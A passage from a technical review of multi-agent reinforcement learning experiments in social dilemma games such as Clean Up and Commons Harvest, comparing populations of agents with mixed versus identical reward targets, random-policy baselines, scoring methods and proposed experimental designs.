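Leibo and colleagues also tested a random policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The table gives the average return per agent when all players are of the same kind. The ranges cover the three learning algorithms.

| Game | Individual reward | Random policy | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.0 | 0.1 | 36.9–188.6 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16.1–16.3 | 30.0 | 51.2–65.7 |
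| Commons Harvest: Closed | 50.6–99.4 | 0.3 | 16.8–27.6 |

In Clean Up, the selfish agents played no better than random after a billion steps of training, and only the agents with a shared reward did significantly better. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per game, which is weak evidence, but *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing with three runs and retuned algorithms. The selfish agents in SocialJax (2025) also earned nothing in Clean Up.

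In the open commons, the selfish agents earned about half as much as the random ones, which harvested poorly and so left apples to regrow. All three algorithms reached almost the same return, probably because the agents quickly ate the starting apples and then had nothing left to eat.

The ranking changes again when the apples are in rooms. Random agents earned almost nothing, probably because they seldom found their way in. Selfish agents did best, likely because a single player can defend a room, so an agent that holds back can eat the later apples itself. But in SocialJax's version of the game, which has a different map and learning algorithm, selfish agents earned far less than agents with a common reward.

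### When learning lowers the return

Perolat and colleagues followed a group of selfish learners in an open commons throughout training. The agents at first chose all their actions at random, and the share of random actions gradually fell to 10%. The beam in this game removed its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Perolat and colleagues divide the training into three phases.

In the first, called naivety, the agents spread out and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful throughout the episode, and the group's return was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They also stopped using the beam, since it didn't benefit them.

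The second phase, tragedy, began after about 900 episodes. The agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples could not recover, and by about halfway through each episode they had taken every apple. The return therefore fell far below its level under random play.

Maturity began around episode 1500. When apples were scarce, the agents learned to remove rivals and take their apples, and they later did this even when apples were more abundant. Because some players were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at once, and the apples recovered. The return rose to slightly above its level before the collapse. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode.

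After thousands of episodes of training, this group's return was only slightly higher than at the start, and the agents had reached it through conflict rather than restraint. A researcher who measured the return only at the start and the end would have missed the collapse and might have concluded that the agents had learned very little.

Random play doesn't protect every commons, though. On a smaller map, Perolat and colleagues note, a single random player sometimes ate all the apples.

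They also estimated the returns of groups with different numbers of agents using the beam. Late in training, the average return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam and the rest did. Selfish learning would not lead to this mix, because each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did. These agents differed in their policies rather than their target rewards, so the result shows only that differences in behaviour can raise the collective return in a commons.

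### Putting returns on a common scale

Returns in different games have different ranges, so researchers often convert them to scores between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues use min-max scoring:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

A random policy often gets the lowest return, and the highest often comes from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test to maximize its own reward.

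In one Clean Up test, agents played alongside others they had not trained with. The random policy had the lowest return, 42.0, and V-MPO with a shared reward had the highest, 271.7. A3C with a shared reward earned 194.4, so its score is (194.4 − 42.0) / (271.7 − 42.0), or 0.66. An agent in such a test can earn a fair amount without contributing anything. The random policy earned only 0.1 when every player was random, so nearly all of its 42.0 here must have come from the other players' cleaning.

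A score also depends on the lowest agent's return. In Coins, a player loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour, and random agents do this constantly. Agapiou and colleagues report that the random policy's return was so far below zero that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. If random play returned −90, mutual defection 0 and the best agent 10, the defectors would score 0.9.

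In the open commons, the worst selfish agents get a lower return than the random policy. Min-max scoring of the returns in the table above gives those agents 0 and the random policy 0.28. Setting zero at the random policy's return instead would give those selfish agents −0.39.

The top of the scale can also mislead, because it is set by a selfish exploiter, and restraint can increase returns in a commons. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) scored agents in Commons Harvest: Open on a scale where random play is 0 and an exploiter is 1. Their best agent, chosen from ten training runs, averaged 1.63.

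### What it takes to beat random play

Random agents in Clean Up produce almost no apples, so a group that clearly beats them must include agents that have learned to clean. A few hard-working cleaners could be enough, and their number can't be inferred from the total return. To beat random play in an open commons, a group has to either hold back from harvesting or keep some of its members away from the apples. Perolat and colleagues' mature agents did the second, so a return above random play doesn't prove cooperation. Agents can also fall below random play because they have become efficient harvesters, so a low return doesn't prove that they failed to learn.

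A random policy has no target and no skill, so if a group with mixed targets beats it, the lead may come entirely from training. A homogeneous group with the same training might have done just as well. Comparing the two groups also requires the same learning algorithm. With the same shared reward in Clean Up, agents trained with the best of Leibo and colleagues' three algorithms earned about five times as much as those trained with the worst.

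## Mixed targets against one target: the main experiment

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained 92 populations of agents in each of two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup. In some populations every agent had the same SVO target, and in the rest the targets differed. The best mixed populations in Cleanup earned more than three times as much as the best homogeneous ones, while in HarvestPatch populations of identical altruists earned more than mixed ones. It is unclear whether differences between agents caused the Cleanup result, because the populations also differed in how altruistic they were on average.

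### The populations

Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, drawn at random, played each episode, so an agent couldn't rely on a particular neighbour to do the cleaning. Twelve populations per game were homogeneous, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. The other 80 were heterogeneous, sixteen at each mean target of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. The standard deviations of their targets ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°.

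These are fairly narrow mixtures. If the targets follow a bell curve with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two-thirds of the agents lie between 67.5° and 82.5°. Even with a standard deviation of 11.3°, fewer than one agent in a hundred would have a target below 45°. A mixed 75° population therefore consists of moderate and strong altruists, with almost no selfish agents.

In a heterogeneous population, the random draw of players makes the targets vary somewhat from one episode to the next. With a standard deviation of 11.3° across the agents' targets, the average for the five players would fall below 70° in about one episode in seven. In a homogeneous population, every draw gives the same targets, although the agents may still have learned different policies.

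McKee and colleagues tuned the penalty weight w on all-altruist groups, which makes the mixed populations' lead in Cleanup more impressive and the altruists' lead in HarvestPatch less impressive.

### Collective return

The table gives the average collective return at the end of training for the populations that matter most to the comparison.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
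|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 45° | 665.9 | 1.1 |
| Homogeneous | 90° | **1552.7** | 563.8 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 764.1 | 6.3 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 1167.9 | **1938.5** |

In HarvestPatch, the identical altruists earned a third more than the mixed 75° populations. This makes sense because the game needs restraint from every agent, and a 90° target pushes all of them towards it. In Cleanup, where some agents have to eat while others clean, the mixed 75° populations earned 3.4 times as much as the identical altruists.

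The totals probably cover all 30 agents in a population rather than the five in a single game. If they covered five, the average player in a mixed 75° Cleanup population would have earned 388. The median would have been similar, because rewards in those populations were fairly even. These sixteen populations alone would then have raised the average median of all 80 mixed populations to about 78, but McKee and colleagues report 14.4. Dividing by 30 instead gives 65 per agent, which would contribute about 13 to that average and fits the reported figure well.

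On this reading, a five-player game of Cleanup yielded a return of about 323 with mixed 75° agents and 94 with identical altruists. The ratio is the same on either reading, but the returns are smaller on this one, which affects comparisons with populations in other experiments.

### Median return

McKee and colleagues gave more weight to the median than to the total because most of the identical altruists' high totals went to a few agents. They compared all 80 mixed populations with all 12 homogeneous ones using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets vary equally.

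Mixed populations had a higher median return than single-target populations in both games. The averages were 27.8 and 15.8 in HarvestPatch (t = 4.21, p < 0.001), and 14.4 and 4.2 in Cleanup (t = 2.43, p = 0.020). The 95% confidence intervals for the difference, calculated from the test statistics, are roughly 6 to 18 in HarvestPatch and 2 to 19 in Cleanup, so the advantage in Cleanup could be large or quite small.

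The mixed populations could do better in this comparison even if differences between agents had no effect, because their mean targets are less extreme. The three homogeneous targets average 45°, as do the five heterogeneous means. But a third of the homogeneous populations have a target of 90°, where a few agents took most of the reward, and another third have a target of 0°. No mixed population has a mean at either extreme. This would give the mixed populations an advantage if the median return peaks somewhere between 45° and 90° for every kind of population.

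The populations with a mean of 45° give a rough idea of how much this matters in HarvestPatch. Mixed and homogeneous populations both shared their rewards almost equally at that mean, so the median should be close to the average. Dividing the totals by 30 gives an average of about 25 for the mixed populations and 22 for the homogeneous ones, a gap of 3, whereas the pooled test found a gap of 12.

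### Mean and spread within the mixed populations

McKee and colleagues also varied the spread of targets at each mean, which allows a more direct check. They fitted a linear model that predicts a mixed population's median return from the mean of its targets, their standard deviation and the interaction between the two. A positive interaction means that spread helps more when the mean is higher.

In HarvestPatch the interaction was positive (β = 0.025, p = 0.030). If the model measures the mean and the spread in degrees, raising the mean from 15° to 75° increases the benefit of each extra degree of spread by 1.5. Over the full range of spreads, from 5.6° to 11.3°, that adds up to about 9, which is sizeable relative to the average median of 27.8. McKee and colleagues describe the pattern more cautiously, as a slight increase with spread among populations with a high mean. The evidence is also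 thin, because they ran the test in two games and a simple correction for that doubles the p-value to 0.06.

In Cleanup, the median rose with the mean, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30), so there was no clear sign that wider mixtures did better as the mean rose. This does not fit well with the idea that differences between agents drive the result, because the mixed populations had their biggest lead in Cleanup.

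The missing interaction doesn't rule out a benefit. The narrowest mixture already had a spread of 5.6°. If a small difference in targets is enough to settle who cleans and who eats, nearly all the benefit could come from increasing the spread from 0° to 5.6°, with hardly any more from increasing it to 11.3°. The model also predicts the median, so it doesn't directly test how spread affects the collective return.

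### No identical agents at 60° or 75°

In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues compared populations whose targets had a mean of 75° and some spread with populations whose targets were all 90°. These populations differed in both mean and spread, and McKee and colleagues trained no homogeneous population at 60° or 75° that could separate the two effects.

Differences between agents may not be needed to explain the Cleanup column of the table. The average target alone would produce almost exactly the same numbers if the collective return were near zero at an average of 45°, about 1900 at 75° and about 560 at 90°.

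A peak like this is plausible. An agent meets a 90° target by earning nothing while the others earn something, so every apple it eats tends to move it away from that target. An agent meets a 75° target by earning about a quarter of what the others earn on average, so it can eat some apples and still be on target.

An experiment in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) supports the same conclusion. Its agents weight their own reward, their team's reward and the reward of the whole system. In a river-cleaning game, when the agents gave all the weight to the system's reward, four ended up cleaning and two picking apples. When they gave it high but not full weight, two cleaned, four picked, and the population earned 33% more.

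Mixed targets could also have an advantage. Five identical agents at 75° can't all earn a quarter of what the others earn, so they face a milder version of the altruists' problem, in which at least one has to take a larger share than its target. In a mixed group, the agent with the lowest target loses least by doing this, so the difference in targets can determine which agent takes more. The 2020 results don't show whether identical 75° agents would have needed that help.

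Mohamed and colleagues gave five Clean Up agents the same target, a bonus that grows with the others' average reward. The agents still split into eaters and cleaners, and the group collected about 1,530 apples per episode. This version of the game differs from McKee and colleagues' in several ways, including a full view of the map, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Even so, 563.8 is clearly not a ceiling for agents with identical targets, especially if that figure covers 30 agents.

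In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more. This fits both explanations, because it shows that an agent's own target affects its behaviour but not that its neighbours need different targets from its own.

### The one matched mean

At 45°, mixed-target and single-target populations have the same average target. The mixed-target populations had higher collective returns, by 98.2 in HarvestPatch and 5.2 in Cleanup.

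How seriously to take these gaps depends on how much populations with the same settings differ from one another. If s is the standard deviation between populations, the standard error of a gap between 4 homogeneous and 16 heterogeneous populations is:

s × √(1/4 + 1/16) = 0.56 × s

McKee and colleagues don't make this calculation, which can only be rough because it assumes that both kinds of population vary equally. McKee, Leibo and colleagues later trained HarvestPatch populations on single maps and found standard deviations of 15% to 20% of the average return (*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2021). The table shows what this range, used as a guide to s, implies for HarvestPatch.

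| HarvestPatch comparison | Gap | Rough standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed 45° ahead of identical 45° | 98 | 60–80 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Identical 90° ahead of mixed 75° | 385 | 114–152 | 2.5–3.4 |

Gaps of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The altruists' lead over the mixed 75° populations therefore looks real, but the lead of the mixed 45° populations is inconclusive. However, some of the variation in the later study may come from the maps. Its populations that trained on a hundred or more maps varied by less than 10%, and with that little variation the 45° gap would be at least about 2.5 standard errors.

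In Cleanup, a standard error for the 45° gap isn't very informative, because both kinds of population had failed. If the totals cover 30 agents, the mixed populations earned 0.2 per agent and the homogeneous ones 0.04. The random policy that Leibo and colleagues tested in their version of the game earned 0.1. Comparing groups that barely clean can't show whether a mixture helps groups that do. There is little doubt about the large Cleanup gap of 1375. By the same formula, it would be within two standard errors only if s were at least about 1230, more than twice the altruists' entire return.

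So the only matched comparison is weakly favourable to mixtures in HarvestPatch, where mixtures lost overall, and uninformative in Cleanup, where they won.

### How later work describes and extends the result

Some later descriptions leave out these complications. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of their team's work at DeepMind, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) write that agents from heterogeneous populations develop "particularly generalised, high-performing policies", and suggest that evolution might favour such diversity because diverse populations do so well. They don't mention that identical altruists had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch. McKee, Leibo and colleagues likewise say that populations benefited from diversity in HarvestPatch, which is true of the median return but not of the total.

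McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained two kinds of population with the same mean target. One had four agents at 45°, and the other had agents at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The mixed population's standard deviation is 33.5°, about three times the widest in the 2020 experiment. They used these populations to test a measure of behavioural diversity, which is roughly the probability that two agents choose different actions in the same situation. It was 0.37 in the mixed populations and 0.30 in the identical ones, a significant difference. The study reports only this measure for the two kinds of population, not their returns, so the comparison doesn't show how mixing targets affected collective return.

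The same study also trained HarvestPatch populations of one, two, four and eight agents without SVO targets. Behavioural diversity rose from 0, when every player was a copy of the same agent, to 0.49 with eight agents. The average reward per agent changed little, from 191.6 to 184.2, and the differences were not significant. In this game, at least, greater behavioural diversity did not by itself raise reward, which is a reason not to infer the returns from the behaviour.

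*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to an independent replication. It trained groups of five agents with the angle penalty in Clean Up and Harvest. The targets for both mixed and homogeneous groups came from a search over settings. In Clean Up, the homogeneous group's target was 30°, and the mixed group's targets had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 11.9°, very close to those of McKee and colleagues' best populations.

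The mixed group performed best by a large margin in Clean Up. In Harvest, the homogeneous group performed best, though the SVO groups did not differ much from most of the other methods. The direction of the result is the same as in 2020 in both games, but the means are even further apart, at 75° and 30°.

If the search tested identical agents near 75° and still selected 30°, that could be evidence that a high average target was not enough and that the spread of targets mattered. But the search could easily have missed a good target after an unlucky run, because Xiang and colleagues found that some groups learned to do very well and others did poorly, with no direct relationship between altruism and return.

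Their evaluation adds to the uncertainty. Training lasted at most a million steps, and from up to 200 saved versions of each method they kept the one with the highest return in the five test episodes. This favours methods whose returns fluctuate. For Clean Up, they kept the mixed group's version from 222,000 steps of training (about 110 episodes) and the homogeneous group's from 258,000 (about 130). With more training, the homogeneous group might have caught up or fallen further behind.

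Madhushani and colleagues extended mixed targets to games with other payoff structures, but compared their mixed agents' behaviour with that of selfish agents. Here too, the average target changed along with the spread.

### An experiment that would separate them

The missing comparison requires homogeneous and heterogeneous populations with the same mean target, in the range where Cleanup groups actually succeed. A suitable design would be:

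1. Train Cleanup populations with means of 60° and 75° and, at each mean, standard deviations of 0°, 5.6° and 11.3°.
2. Choose the penalty weight w separately for each combination, with the same number of trials, so that the tuning doesn't favour any of them.
3. Fix those settings and train new populations from scratch with random seeds that played no part in the tuning. Mohamed and colleagues did this with three seeds for tuning and eight for the final results.
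4. Train homogeneous populations at many other targets, for example every 5° from 0° to 90°, and repeat the best one with new seeds.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) examines when a heterogeneous team outperforms the best homogeneous one, which is a stricter comparison. By that standard, a mixed population must outperform identical agents with any target, not just those with the same mean. The 2020 experiment shows only that the best homogeneous return in Cleanup is at least about 564, so the mixed 75° populations' lead over the best homogeneous population is at most 1375.

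Matching the means in degrees suits the angle penalty. Suppose two agents have targets of 60° and 90° and both observe an angle of 40°. Their gaps are 20° and 50°, which average 35°, the same as the gap for an agent with a 75° target. As long as agents fall short of their targets, a mixed group and a homogeneous group with the same mean target have the same average gap. The weighted sum doesn't have this property, because sines and cosines don't average in the same way.

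The experimenters would also need to check the targets that the agents actually receive. If 30 targets are drawn at random with a standard deviation of 11.3°, their average will typically differ from the intended mean by about 2°. That could matter if the return changes quickly with the mean, so it would be safer to space the targets evenly around it. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) used a comparable design for simulated societies of language models, holding the average of every personality trait at the midpoint and varying only the spread. It analysed the spread that each society actually had, and collective accuracy rose with that spread (r = 0.77). However, personality traits aren't target rewards, and the societies weren't playing a social dilemma.

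Eight populations per combination would probably be enough for Cleanup, because the gap to explain is very large and the standard error of the difference between the means of two sets of eight is half the standard deviation between populations. If identical 75° agents earned close to 1900, the average target would account for almost all of the mixed populations' lead. If they earned about 560 or less, the differences between agents would account for the lead. If they earned around 1250, each would account for about half.

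## Targets for an agent's own reward, and other differences between agents

Groups can also mix agents that differ in how much they dislike inequality, how much reward satisfies them or how fast they learn. Such groups often cooperated better than uniform ones, but in most of the experiments the group's average for the trait changed along with the mix, as it did with SVO targets. The clearest exception is *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), which kept the average learning rate fixed. Selfish agents with different rates learned to cooperate, while agents that all had the average rate ended up defecting.

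### One preference for the whole group

The "self-referenced" preferences of Mohamed and colleagues are a way of estimating what other agents earn, not targets for an agent's own reward, despite the name. Each agent trains a small model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the model to what another agent saw and did. For example, an agent that has earned 10 by walking through an open door will estimate a reward of 10 when it sees another agent do the same. These estimates then replace the true rewards in an ordinary social preference.

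Every agent in a group had the same preference, and there was no random policy for comparison, so the experiments can't show whether mixed preferences help, only how much a homogeneous group can earn. The table gives average collective returns over eight training runs. "Benevolence" is a bonus that grows with the other agents' average reward.

| Shared preference | Others' rewards | Escape Room (5 agents) | Clean Up (5 agents) | Commons Harvest (7 agents) |
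|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | Not used | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolence | True | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolence | Estimated | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| SVO | True | 14.9 | 1,405 | 744 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

In Escape Room, an agent at the door receives a reward of 10 if at least three of the five agents pull a lever at the same time, and each pull reduces the puller's reward by 1. The highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull and two leave. Several groups with a single shared preference reached this total, so no mixture of preferences could have earned more. The same agents pulled the lever in every episode, even though all five had the same preference.

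Inequity aversion with true rewards probably had a low return in Clean Up because the agents' records of past rewards make a cleaner look badly off. Agents stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so tuning selected a weak one. The version with estimated rewards also counts what each agent can expect to earn next, which roughly doubled the return in Clean Up compared with the same method without this addition.

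In one version of Clean Up, apples are worth double to two of the five agents. Whichever preference the group had, those two ate about as many apples as the others, and so earned about twice as much. The difference in objectives had little visible effect on behaviour, which isn't very surprising, since doubling all of a selfish agent's rewards doesn't change its best policy. Doubling them does, however, make a social preference of the same weight count for less.

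### Inequity aversion in some of the agents

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues varied how many of five agents were averse to inequality. Such an agent learns from this formula:

utility = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The average shortfall is how far the agent's reward record is behind the other agents' records on average, counting zero for any agent it is level with or ahead of. The average lead is the same measure in the other direction. Hughes and colleagues call the penalty on the shortfall disadvantageous inequity aversion, or loosely "envy", and the penalty on the lead advantageous inequity aversion, or "guilt". They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

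These weights lead to very different behaviour. Suppose an agent has a record of 2 and its four neighbours have records of 6, 1, 1 and 1. Its average shortfall is 4/4 = 1, so the envy penalty is 5 per step, as much as five apples. Its average lead is 3/4, so the guilt penalty is only about 0.04 per step. If the agent fines the leader with its beam, it loses 1 and the leader loses 50. The agent is now level with the other three neighbours and far ahead of the former leader, so the envy penalty disappears, which makes up for the agent's loss within a step.

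In Harvest, a single envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the agents that over-harvested. Guilt helped only slightly there, even when all five agents had it. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a large collective return, with two of them doing most of the cleaning, but the benefit depended on having enough guilty agents. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, probably because a fine can teach an agent to stop eating, which is enough in Harvest, but doesn't teach it to clean.

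The benefit also depended on timing, and it disappeared in both games when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. The penalties seem to work by lowering an agent's reward as soon as it acts greedily, when the loss would otherwise come hundreds of steps later.

Changing the number of averse agents also changed the group's average aversion, although the group size, game and learning algorithm stayed the same. In Cleanup the gain came from adding better-behaved agents, whereas in Harvest it came from adding an enforcer, whose fines changed what the selfish agents learned. The Harvest result shows that a mixed group can be good enough, but not that it beats a uniform one. A test of groups with the same average aversion would compare one agent with α = 5 and four with α = 0 against five agents with α = 1.

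Some evidence suggests that the mixed group could win such a test. When all seven agents in Mohamed and colleagues' Commons Harvest had inequity aversion based on true rewards, their collective return averaged −1,935, a negative total that only fines could have produced. The runs varied widely, and the 95% confidence interval extends more than 4,500 either side of that average. The group size, learning algorithm and penalty weights also differed from those of Hughes and colleagues, so this is only weak evidence that one enforcer can be better than seven.

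### Mixed moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put agents with different kinds of moral reward into one population. Some were consequentialist, with rewards that depended on outcomes, others were rewarded for following a norm or for a combination of virtues, and some were selfish. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could choose their partners.

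The game stayed the same while the proportions of agent types varied. Some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation, and prosocial and antisocial agents interacted in less straightforward ways.

Changing the proportions also changes how moral the population is on average, so a higher overall rate of cooperation is weak evidence about the effect of mixing types. The behaviour of the selfish agents is more informative. Suppose ten selfish agents never cooperate, and an experimenter replaces four of them with agents that always do. Cooperation rises to 40% even if the other six don't change. If it rises to 55%, the six selfish agents must be cooperating 25% of the time, and the extra 15 percentage points come from how the types affect one another.

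The steering that Tennant and colleagues observed and the policing in Harvest are both effects of this second kind. Neither effect shows that the selfish agents were useful, because a population of only the helpful moral type might have cooperated even more.

### A target level that sets the learning rate

*Improved cooperation by balancing exploration and exploitation in intertemporal social dilemma tasks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) came closest to this report's question. Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave each agent a target level for its own reward and compared groups with mixed targets, groups with a single target, and random play.

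Their target works differently from the set points described earlier, which turn reward above the target into a penalty. Here the agent always learns from its plain reward, and the target only determines how fast it learns:

learning rate = 0.001 × max(target − recent reward, 0) / target

Recent reward is what the agent earned over the last five steps. Suppose two agents have each eaten three apples in that time, for a reward of 30. The one with a target of 60 is halfway there and learns at a rate of 0.0005, while the one with a target of 20 has passed its target, so it learns nothing and keeps its current policy. Cheng and colleagues describe a high rate as exploration and a low one as exploitation, though the rate affects how much an agent revises its estimates, not how often it tries new actions.

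Six agents played a game similar to Cleanup, with waste in one half of the map and apples in the other. An apple was worth 10, and a high target was at least 50, the most an agent could earn in five steps by eating. Agents with high targets therefore almost never stopped learning. A low target was at most what an agent would earn by cleaning at every step, which was 25 if it cleared one piece of waste at a time.

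Groups that used the target-based learning rate reached a collective return of 2,200 to 2,500. Groups with a fixed rate of 0.001 reached 1,300 to 1,600, and random play reached 700 to 1,000. Since the target-based rate cannot exceed 0.001, the agents with targets did better by learning more slowly or by stopping.

Cheng and colleagues then compared three kinds of group:

- **Mixed:** three agents with low targets and three with high ones. This group had the highest return. The low-target agents mostly cleaned and the high-target agents mostly ate.
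- **All high:** every agent kept looking for apples, and the group earned less than the mixed one.
- **All low:** this group earned the least, less even than random play. Its agents did not go after apples greedily, since modest rewards were enough to satisfy them.

On the face of it, this is the result that supporters of mixed targets would hope for. But there are several problems with it.

The most serious limitation is that no group had six agents with the same medium target. The mixed group's average target lies between those of the two uniform groups, so the experiment has the same gap as the SVO experiment in Cleanup. If a medium target is simply better than an extreme one, six agents with a target of about 40 might have done as well as the mixed group.

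In the mixed group, the three agents with low targets started among the waste, and the three with high targets started among the apples. Low-target agents soon stop learning, so they may have stayed near the waste partly because they started there. Swapping the starting areas would show how much of the division of work came from the targets.

The game is also a milder dilemma than Cleanup, because agents receive a reward of 5 for each piece of waste they clean. An agent clears all the waste in its view at once, so clearing three pieces would bring a larger reward than eating an apple. The collective return includes these cleaning rewards, so it can rise without anyone eating more apples. Cheng and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of dilemma.

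### Different learning rates with the same average

Wolfe and Plotkin ran the comparison missing from Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but only for learning rates. Their agents have no target rewards. All are selfish and have the same objective, so every population is homogeneous in that respect.

In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses c = 0.5 and gives its partner b = 1. Its strategy consists of reciprocity, p, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness, q, the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. At each learning step, all 2,500 agents play one another, and each adjusts p and q in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. The learning rate determines the size of the adjustment.

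Whether cooperation pays depends on the partner. If agent 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds, agent 2 cooperates in a fraction

x₂ = q₂ + (p₂ − q₂) × x₁

Agent 1's average payoff is b × x₂ − c × x₁. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers that payoff by c and raises it by b × (p₂ − q₂). With these payoffs, agent 1 gains by cooperating more only if p₂ − q₂ is above 0.5. The difference is 1 against a tit-for-tat player, which copies its partner's last move, so cooperating more raises agent 1's payoff. If the other agent always defects or always cooperates, the difference is 0 and cooperating more lowers agent 1's payoff.

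Every agent in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average. Agents in both populations started with random strategies.

1. At first there were too few reciprocal partners for cooperation to pay, so agents in both populations became less forgiving and less reciprocal.
2. Fast learners soon came close to always defecting. Slow learners that started with high reciprocity hadn't moved far by then. Among so many defectors, their forgiveness kept falling but their reciprocity hardly changed.
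3. Once nobody forgave, the mixed population had more unconditional defectors than the uniform one, but it also had more strongly reciprocal agents.
4. Those agents made cooperation worthwhile for the others. The mixed population moved to tit-for-tat and then to a generous version that forgives about half of all defections. The uniform population ended in universal defection.

Two generous agents earn about 0.499 each per round, almost as much as two that always cooperate. Two defectors earn 0.0005. Agents that cooperated at random half the time would earn 0.25, so the mixed learners do much better than chance and the uniform learners much worse.

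The average rate was the same in both populations, so it can't explain this gap. A different shared rate would probably not have helped, because when the steps are small, it only changes how quickly the population follows the same path. Wolfe and Plotkin also varied the spread of the rates while keeping the average at 0.2, and found that populations with more varied rates could cooperate at lower ratios of benefit to cost.

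The variation in rates has to be present early, while there are still reciprocal strategies to preserve. After forgiveness had collapsed, giving the mixed population a low uniform rate did not prevent cooperation, and giving the uniform population mixed rates did not rescue it. Variation also helps a population recover. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations of each kind. The mixed populations always returned to full reciprocity, and the uniform ones never did.

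This is good evidence that a mixture can help in itself, but it may not carry over to groups playing Cleanup:

- **Group size.** With 1,000 agents, the outcome was nearly the same in every simulation. With 10, often only a minority of populations cooperated, and Cleanup groups usually have five to seven agents.
- **Noise.** A uniform population also reached a similar cooperative outcome when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to its learning steps. Agents with neural networks learn from noisy samples anyway, so they may already get some of this benefit without different rates.
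- **The game.** These agents adjust two probabilities and can calculate exactly which change would help them. They don't have to discover how to clean a river.

The mechanism may also explain Cheng and colleagues' result. Their low-target agents are also slow learners, so they may help the group by keeping useful habits that faster learners abandon. To test this, an experimenter could give three agents permanently low learning rates and remove the targets. If the group did as well as before, the targets would matter only because they slow down learning.

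### One target in unequal circumstances

Agents can share a target and still have different incentives if their circumstances differ. Fairness-based rewards usually rest on the assumption that agents are equals, so that a gap in rewards means one of them is being greedy. Demir and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, using the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

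| Choices | First prisoner | Prisoner with a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year | 6 years |
| Only the first cooperates | 3 years | 5 years |
| Only the second cooperates | 0 years | 8 years |
| Both defect | 2 years | 7 years |

The second prisoner always saves one year by defecting. A fairness penalty for envy adds one year for each year that their sentence exceeds the other prisoner's. If both cooperate, the second prisoner serves six years, five more than the first, for a total of 11. If the second prisoner defects against a cooperator, they serve five years, two more than the first, for a total of 7. Defecting now saves four years instead of one, so the penalty makes the dilemma worse. Rescaling each prisoner's outcomes to run from 0 to 1 fixes this, because both prisoners then get the same score, 0.67, when both cooperate.

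Inequity aversion also failed in Demir and colleagues' Harvest game. The angle penalty had led low-reward agents to fire at high-reward ones, but under inequity aversion the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

The size of the penalty helps explain this. Suppose all ten agents have eaten equally often. The five low-reward agents, who get 0.5 per apple, have records of 1, and the five high-reward agents, who get 1.5, have records of 3. Each low-reward agent is then 2 behind five of its nine neighbours, an average shortfall of 1.1 across all nine. With α at 3, the value Demir and colleagues used, it loses 3.3 per step. That is more than six times what it gets for an apple, and it can't close the gap by eating as often as the others.

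Differences in ability also caused problems. When five of the ten agents had a wider beam but apples were worth the same to everyone, inequity aversion raised returns and reduced fighting compared with selfish learning. However, it also widened the gap between the two types of agent.

With Demir and colleagues' three corrections (rescaled records, local information and agent-specific weights), both types of agent cooperated in Harvest. The groups had unequal circumstances before and after the corrections, so the improvement doesn't show whether inequality itself helps a group.

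It does raise the possibility that unequal agents need unequal preferences. In the corrected angle penalty for Harvest, high-reward agents had a weight 1.5 times that of low-reward agents. But the low-reward agents kept the original weight, so the average weight rose by a quarter, and the other two corrections were made at the same time. To isolate the effect of unequal weights, the comparison group would need those two corrections and 1.25 times the original weight for all ten agents.

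## How different targets become different jobs

Different targets can raise a group's return by determining which agents do the unrewarded work. In Cleanup, this produces a stable division of labour in which some agents clean the river while others pick apples. Agents with identical targets can also divide the work, but something other than their targets has to determine who does what.

### Five agents and one river

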